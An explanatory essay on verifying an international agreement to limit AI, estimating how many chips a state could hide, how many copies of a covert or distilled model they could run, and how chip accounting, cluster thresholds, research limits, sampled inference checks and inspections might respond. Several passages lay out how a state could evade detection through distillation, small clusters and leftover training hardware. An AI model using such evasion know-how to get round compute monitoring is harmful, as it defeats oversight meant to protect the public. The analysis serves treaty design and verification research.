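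*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that verifiers could find 98.5% of existing chips, most of them in data centres too large to hide and the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI computing capacity is in large data centres that a state could declare. If verifiers missed 1.5% of 200 million H100e, 3 million H100e would still be unaccounted for.

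The MIRI and AI Futures Project figures look far apart mainly because they apply to different years. The MIRI author gives no date for the guess of 10,000 to 500,000 chips. If it refers to a world stock of about 20 million, the level in Epoch's recent data, it is 0.05% to 2.5% of the total. That range contains the AI Futures Project's 0.1% to 1.4%, which comes to between 200,000 and 2.8 million H100e because the scenario assumes ten times as many chips. If a state can hide a fixed share of the world's chips, it can hide many more when an agreement starts three years later.

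The estimates also measure different things. The AI Futures Project estimates how much a state could collect before the rules take effect. The MIRI author estimates how much would stay hidden after inspectors had used every available method, and expects that amount to fall as chips wear out.

Verifiers would struggle to check either figure because they don't know how many chips a state has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls China's total an unanswered question. It tries to count every chip that China could have obtained, and a companion article estimates the total from what Chinese models need for training and use. Any error in the total carries directly into an estimate of the hidden stock. The uncertainty about smuggling alone spans 1.3 million H100e, or 26 times what a million copies of the reference teacher would need.

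Most of these estimates leave out consumer hardware, which is easier to justify for training a model than for running one. According to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), training one frontier model on linked consumer devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no state could arrange in secret. The largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. But copies of a finished model don't have to exchange data as training chips do, and a student model with 30 billion parameters fits on one gaming card. A chip register that covered only data-centre hardware would miss models run this way.

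### What the hidden stock could run

The table converts these estimates into copies of the reference teacher and its student. It assumes that every hidden chip is available for inference and treats each H100e as one H100. The AI Futures Project's percentages apply to a world stock of 200 million.

| Hidden stock | H100e | Copies of the teacher | Copies of the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster that trained the reference model | 3,400 | 68,000 | 1.1 million |
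| MIRI author's guess, low end | 10,000 | 200,000 | 3.3 million |
| AI Futures Project, low end | 200,000 | 4 million | 67 million |
| MIRI author's guess, high end, and the project in *AI 2040* | 500,000 | 10 million | 170 million |
| AI Futures Project, median | 1.5 million | 30 million | 500 million |
| AI Futures Project, high end | 2.8 million | 56 million | 930 million |

Ten thousand copies of the undistilled teacher would take up 5% of the installation size in the smallest published estimate. Any of the estimated sizes would be enough for a discovery, an intelligence campaign or most kinds of military support, so the state would have no reason to build.

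A million copies of the teacher need 50,000 H100s. With a hidden stock of 10,000, the state would have to add 40,000 chips and about 52 MW, well above the 10,000 H100e that satellites can find at an unconcealed site. With a hidden stock of 40,000 or more, the addition would be no larger than D, and with 50,000 the state would need no new chips. Every other published estimate in the table exceeds 50,000. A state that tried to conceal the new site might also escape notice with a stock of only 10,000, since Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e.

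Distillation removes the exception, because a million copies of the student take 3,000 chips. Better software would eventually remove it for the teacher's full ability too. At the earlier rates of improvement, the work of a million teacher copies would fit on 10,000 H100s after about a year and a half in the high case and four years in the low case. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* raised a more extreme version of this problem. If researchers discovered a very efficient algorithm for superintelligence, and both governments knew it, each could run many such systems without the other knowing.

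The AI Futures Project is less worried about covert projects than the table might suggest, but it mainly assesses whether they could develop superintelligence first. A reader's comment on the project's blog quotes its estimate that in this scenario, a covert project has less than a 10% chance of both staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. Alexander reports its calculation that the hidden 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Both arguments depend on the hidden stock being small compared with the legal one, which slows research and training. A state that already has a useful covert model can run it without winning that race.

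The same commenter objects that a covert project could benefit a state even if it never won, because the agreement would slow the other side in the meantime. If so, a low chance of winning might not deter a state from hiding chips, which it could also use to run whatever model the project produced.

### Chips left over from training

Estimates of the stock of hidden chips vary by a factor of nearly 300, but a verifier can reason about how a state could use its model without choosing between them. A state that trained its model on hidden chips still has those chips when training ends, and they are enough for most of the uses described earlier.

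The 3,400 chips drew about 4.5 MW during training, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. If verifiers missed them then, they would see little new when the chips started running the model, because the building, cooling and power connection would be the same. A model ten times larger would be easier to catch during training. Training it in 100 days would take about 340,000 H100s and over 400 MW, more than the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten consider. Once it was trained, running 10,000 copies would take only 5,000 chips and 6.5 MW. Verifiers therefore have their best chance of finding the hardware for large models during training.

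The argument fails if the state loses its chips. Verifiers might find and seize the cluster, for example after an informant comes forward. The state could still have the model, a file of about a terabyte, but it would have to obtain new chips (500 for 10,000 copies of the teacher) while inspectors watched it closely.

Wear is a slower problem. The MIRI author knows of no good estimate of how long AI chips last. If 10% failed each year, about 1,200 of the 3,400 would still work after ten years, enough to run 24,000 copies of the teacher. Better software could more than make up for the lost chips. Even if efficiency improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, the cluster could do more work each year unless over a third of its chips failed annually.

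A state that stole its model, or trained it on declared chips that it can no longer misuse, has no training cluster available to run it. It would have to acquire hardware before using the model on any scale, and the original expectation is most plausible in these two cases. But 500 chips are too few for satellites to find, so detection would depend on chip records, insiders or intelligence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests preventing theft with security strong enough to stop a model's parameters from leaving a data centre. Verifiers could then monitor the data centre to see how the model is used.

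Using the model across an economy could also take more capacity than is left over from training. Ten million copies of the teacher would take 500,000 H100s, about 150 times the reference training cluster. That is the top of the MIRI author's range, but only a third of the AI Futures Project's median. A hundred million copies would take 5 million H100s, more than any of the estimates, and the state would have to build data centres large enough for satellites to see. Even a hundred million copies of the student would fit within the AI Futures Project's median stock.

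## How an agreement could respond

If a state can run a useful covert model on chips left over from training, negotiators can't count on new construction to reveal it. Most of the measures they might use instead appear in a draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence but lets people go on using existing models. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of what it took to train the reference teacher, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need its approval.

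### Accounting for chips from the factory onward

Under the draft, inspectors would follow AI chips through every stage of production, from memory and processors to finished servers. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write it off and repair it later. The coalition's governing council could also cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.

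These rules would stop the hidden stock from growing, but only wear or discovery would shrink it. Suppose the cluster that trained the reference model started with 3,400 chips, and 10% of those still working failed each year. It would take 18 years to fall to 500 chips, the number needed to run 10,000 copies of the teacher. At a 25% failure rate, it would take a little under seven years. Running 10,000 copies of the student takes only 30 chips, and the cluster would take 45 years to fall to that number at the lower failure rate and 16 at the higher one.

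Even these times apply only if software stops improving. At the low rate of improvement used earlier, better software would more than make up for the lost chips in both cases, so wear helps verifiers only if something else slows efficiency gains.

The cost of monitoring production is modest because few companies make the key parts, and inspectors can easily tell AI chips from phone chips. Scher and colleagues also consider banning new AI chips. That would reduce the risk of diversion, but the world would lose the benefits of using those chips legally.

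### Lowering the size that must be declared

The draft requires owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more memory than the 1,280 GB those chips have together. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are connected by fast links or work together on a task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

Scher and colleagues chose the limit mainly with training in mind. The table lists their estimates of training time, which assume efficient use of the chips, alongside the number of copies the same chips could run.

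| Cluster | Time to train with 10^24 operations | Copies of the teacher | Copies of the student | When the draft expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100e | 12 days | 20,000 | 330,000 | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | 117 days | 2,000 | 33,000 | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 320, slightly slower | 5,300 | Year 2 |
| 1 H100e | 32 years | None | 330 | Never |

A 16-chip cluster is nearly useless for training a forbidden model, but it is just big enough to run the reference teacher. The coalition could lower the limit to 8 chips, an option the draft mentions. Eight H100s can't hold the teacher at 8 bits per parameter, though they can at 4 bits. Even a lower limit on cluster size wouldn't rule out the student, because it fits on a single chip.

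The rule is more useful against larger deployments of the teacher. Ten thousand copies of the teacher need 500 chips, about 31 times the limit, while the same number of students need only 30, less than twice the limit. The draft forbids owners to split up a cluster to avoid declaring it, and every additional site also means more people and purchases that could expose the state.

Enforcement gets harder as the limit falls. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Consumer hardware is even harder to monitor. By the ratio Baker and colleagues use, 16 H100s equal about 48 high-end gaming cards, and 10,000 students would need about 90 cards. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

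The limits on training leave a similar gap. Training the reference student from scratch takes about 2 × 10^23 operations, enough to require approval. Adapting an existing small model takes only about 6 × 10^21 by the earlier estimate, so nobody would have to report it. To catch distillation at that scale, the coalition would have to review far more small projects, most of them harmless.

### Limiting research into efficiency

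Any fixed limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so the largest cluster that verifiers can safely ignore has to shrink at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall below one H100 in about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation required by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

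The draft therefore restricts research as well as hardware. The restrictions cover research on methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to develop, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

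If the restrictions worked perfectly, a million copies of the teacher would still need 50,000 H100s. Without the restrictions, that number would fall to 1,900 after three years in the high case. But no restriction can withdraw methods that are already public, so a state could still distil its model on the first day of the agreement and cut the number of chips it needs by a factor of 17.

Defining what to restrict is also hard. The article focuses on training methods, while the commentary extends it to inference algorithms. Companies that legally run old models would still want to run them more cheaply, and much of that work is routine engineering. For example, one repair to the serving program SGLang raised output by 27%. Banning such repairs would burden every legal operator, but exempting them would let operators of hidden chips make the same savings.

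Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier development, so tracking many of the most important people looks possible. They cite a precedent from the 1990s, when an international centre kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. But they concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice. A covert model could also do some of the research itself.

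The draft acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". Restrictions also carry a strategic risk, because a state that kept improving its algorithms in secret would gain a larger advantage over rivals that had stopped.

### The case for open algorithms

The AI Futures Project would do nearly the opposite. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised its proposal in July as slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In *AI 2040*, companies publish almost all their algorithms and experiments but keep their models' parameters secret. Governments limit how fast algorithms improve, and publication removes much of the commercial reward for finding a better one first. Models become more capable mainly because companies train them on more chips, in data centres that both governments monitor.

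The reason for this choice appears in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research. Better algorithms also help covert projects that learn of them, whereas new monitored data centres help only legal projects. The AI Futures Project estimates that rapid AI-driven progress in AI research would be about six times slower with a tenth of the computing capacity. If that relationship held for the next factor of ten, a covert project with a hundredth of the legal projects' capacity would take about 36 times as long.

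Critics reply that public efficiency gains also help covert projects, and the project's own rough estimates support their point. The project expects about 67% of algorithmic progress to leak to covert projects under full openness, 47% if researchers work inside secured sites that release only approved reports, and 14% if the researchers also can't leave those sites.

For a state that already has a covert model, these percentages affect how many chips it needs to run it. Suppose legal algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and the state gained the leaked share of that improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. After three years, running a million copies of the teacher would take about 5,500 chips under full openness and 31,500 under the strictest secrecy. A state with 10,000 hidden chips could run that many copies only under full openness. For 10,000 copies, the level of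 secrecy hardly matters, because the 3,400 chips left over from training are enough either way.

These figures overstate the difference if governments succeed in slowing algorithmic progress, as the plan intends. Even so, the argument that computing capacity doesn't spread is mainly about who develops superintelligence first. It is weaker when applied to the use of existing models, because a state can benefit from running a model it already has without catching up in research. The AI Futures Project considers the question unsettled, and one of its priorities for further work on covert projects is finding a better way to limit the capability they can gain through distillation.

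Openness is also meant to improve oversight, because outside experts can judge a safety claim better if they can see the research behind it. The project worries more about badly designed regulation than about covert projects. Tom Davidson objects that the plan adds "dry tinder", a large stock of legal chips that governments or companies could quickly redirect to a race if the agreement collapsed. Limiting chips instead would reduce that danger and might be easier to enforce, but it would make each hidden chip more valuable.

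### Checking which models run on declared chips

A state without hidden chips might run its covert model in a declared data centre. Simple checks wouldn't stop it. Slow connections between chips can prevent training, but they allow inference with any model. MIRI's *Summary* of its earlier work on verification suggests chips designed to perform only inference, but these could still run a covert model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verifying what an existing model is doing is much harder than detecting the creation of a new one.

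A more detailed check would identify the model behind each piece of work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes devices that record the data entering and leaving the servers. The operator keeps the records, and the Verifier receives only a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the data. Later, the Verifier picks some records at random, and the operator loads them into a sealed computer with no outside connection. This computer repeats the work with the approved model the operator declared. If a student had produced the original text, the approved model's output wouldn't match it.

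A small footprint gives little protection against random checks. If a fraction f of all work is forbidden and the Verifier checks n samples, the chance of finding at least one violation is

chance = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a state ran 10,000 copies of the student on 30 chips in a declared fleet of a million. If every chip did an equal share, forbidden work would make up 0.003% of the total. A sample of 100,000 pieces of work would have a 95% chance of including some of it, and Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions a day. The system doesn't have to catch every violation, because a state that must stay hidden fails if it is caught once.

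False alarms could undermine this. If ordinary faults caused one honest record in 10,000 to fail the check, the same sample would produce about ten false alarms and three real ones. An operator could dismiss a real violation as a malfunction, or a Verifier could mistake a malfunction for cheating. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure the usual error rate beforehand and agree on how to investigate a mismatch.

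The design is a working draft, published partly so that experts can point out its mistakes. It depends on guards and inspections to prevent tampering. Since neither government would trust the other's chips, each would repeat the security calculations on hardware from its own suppliers. Cankaya wants the additions to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Rodriguez and Cox report that the verification planned in *AI 2040* would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

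Exemptions could be a bigger problem than cost. Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors might have less access to sensitive military and intelligence facilities, which are natural places to use a covert model for strategic purposes. Checks on declared chips would also miss a model running on hidden ones.

### Catching the training run

Scher and colleagues argue that governments should act before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once a model can cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement has to control inference as well as training, which requires more invasive measures. The reference deployment supports giving priority to controls on training. Training the teacher took 3,400 chips for 100 days. That is about seven times as many chips as it takes to run 10,000 copies of the teacher, and over a hundred times as many as it takes to run 10,000 copies of the student.

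Early detection helps only if governments respond quickly. Daley calls for evidence which monitors can read during training, a rapid process for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps, from closer inspection to loss of market access.

Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council's first members would be the United States and China, and it could order an inspection only by consensus. Each could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, although a refusal would look suspicious. Inspectors would also need good intelligence about where to look, because the draft allows at most 20 such inspections per country each year, and the estimate cited earlier is that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide exceed 0.1 MW.

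Governments that found a covert model in use could still seize its chips, impose sanctions or demand closer monitoring, and the draft permits sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. But destroying hardware doesn't destroy every copy of the model, and a state could replace 30 chips much more easily than a training cluster. Detection in use may come too late, so an agreement would be safer treating it as a bonus than relying on it.

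Giving priority to training has its own weakness, because a state that steals a finished model doesn't have to train it. The AI Futures Project asks whether governments could tell early on if such theft is preventable. In *AI 2040*, governments resume building larger models only once they are confident they can prevent such theft.

### Revising thresholds and testing at several inference budgets

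An agreement could adjust its thresholds to efficiency gains instead of stopping them. The MIRI draft schedules a full review every three years. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a training run at an unchanged threshold could, by the first review, achieve what would have taken 27 times as much computation when the agreement began.

The draft would therefore let the head of the technical body lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Because either power could refuse, neither could weaken or tighten the agreement alone. A state that benefited from an outdated threshold could withhold its consent.

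To know when a threshold is out of date, the coalition has to test what models below it can do. DeepSeek's R1 matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 after about 3.5 × 10^24 training operations, roughly a third of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* (2026) that a single test is not enough, because a model's performance depends on how long it may reason. Caparelli Piochi wants developers to declare the largest reasoning budget that users can choose, and to test for dangerous capabilities at that budget and at lower ones.

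Agents complicate such tests. An agent may call a model hundreds of times for one task, so a limit on reasoning per call doesn't limit the total. A model that looks harmless when it answers one question might find a way into a computer system if it could search the web, run programs and try again.

Nobody would submit a covert model for testing, so these tests help only indirectly. They show how capable a small model can become when it reasons for longer, which helps negotiators judge how low a threshold has to be. They might also expose a student that its owner had passed off as an ordinary small model, if it did far better than a model with its declared training should. Caparelli Piochi notes that the proposed reforms don't cover distillation, and suggests a separate duty to disclose a model's origins. That would help with honest developers, but a state hiding the teacher would also lie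 about where the student came from.

### When closer monitoring makes agreement harder

Several of these responses would give foreign inspectors a more detailed view of how a state uses its computers, which Daley warns can make an agreement less likely. A military programme, an intelligence service and a commercial laboratory may all use the same cluster. Even summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computers are or how quickly it could mobilise them in a crisis. A rival could also store the reports and use better AI to extract more from them later.

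Daley describes a feedback loop. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. Small deployments are likely to intensify the loop, because someone can always describe another group of 30 chips that existing checks might miss.

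Cankaya thinks coarse totals, such as the share of computing spent on training, aren't enough to detect covert use, so wants evidence about every piece of work. Daley would address the same difficulty by designing monitoring that separates proof of compliance from everything else it might reveal, and by letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected and kept. Cankaya tries to achieve this separation with hashes and sealed computers. Daley reports that researchers have reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this can be done for a whole agreement against a hostile government.

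Daley also recommends that experts from both sides test verification systems together before negotiating positions become fixed. A similar group of experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system. AI verification would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision.

Technical tests can measure how large a deployment might escape notice, but governments have to decide how much of that risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They could not agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify without inspections. An AI agreement could likewise exclude small deployments, but its members would then have to accept that some covert use might go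 undetected.
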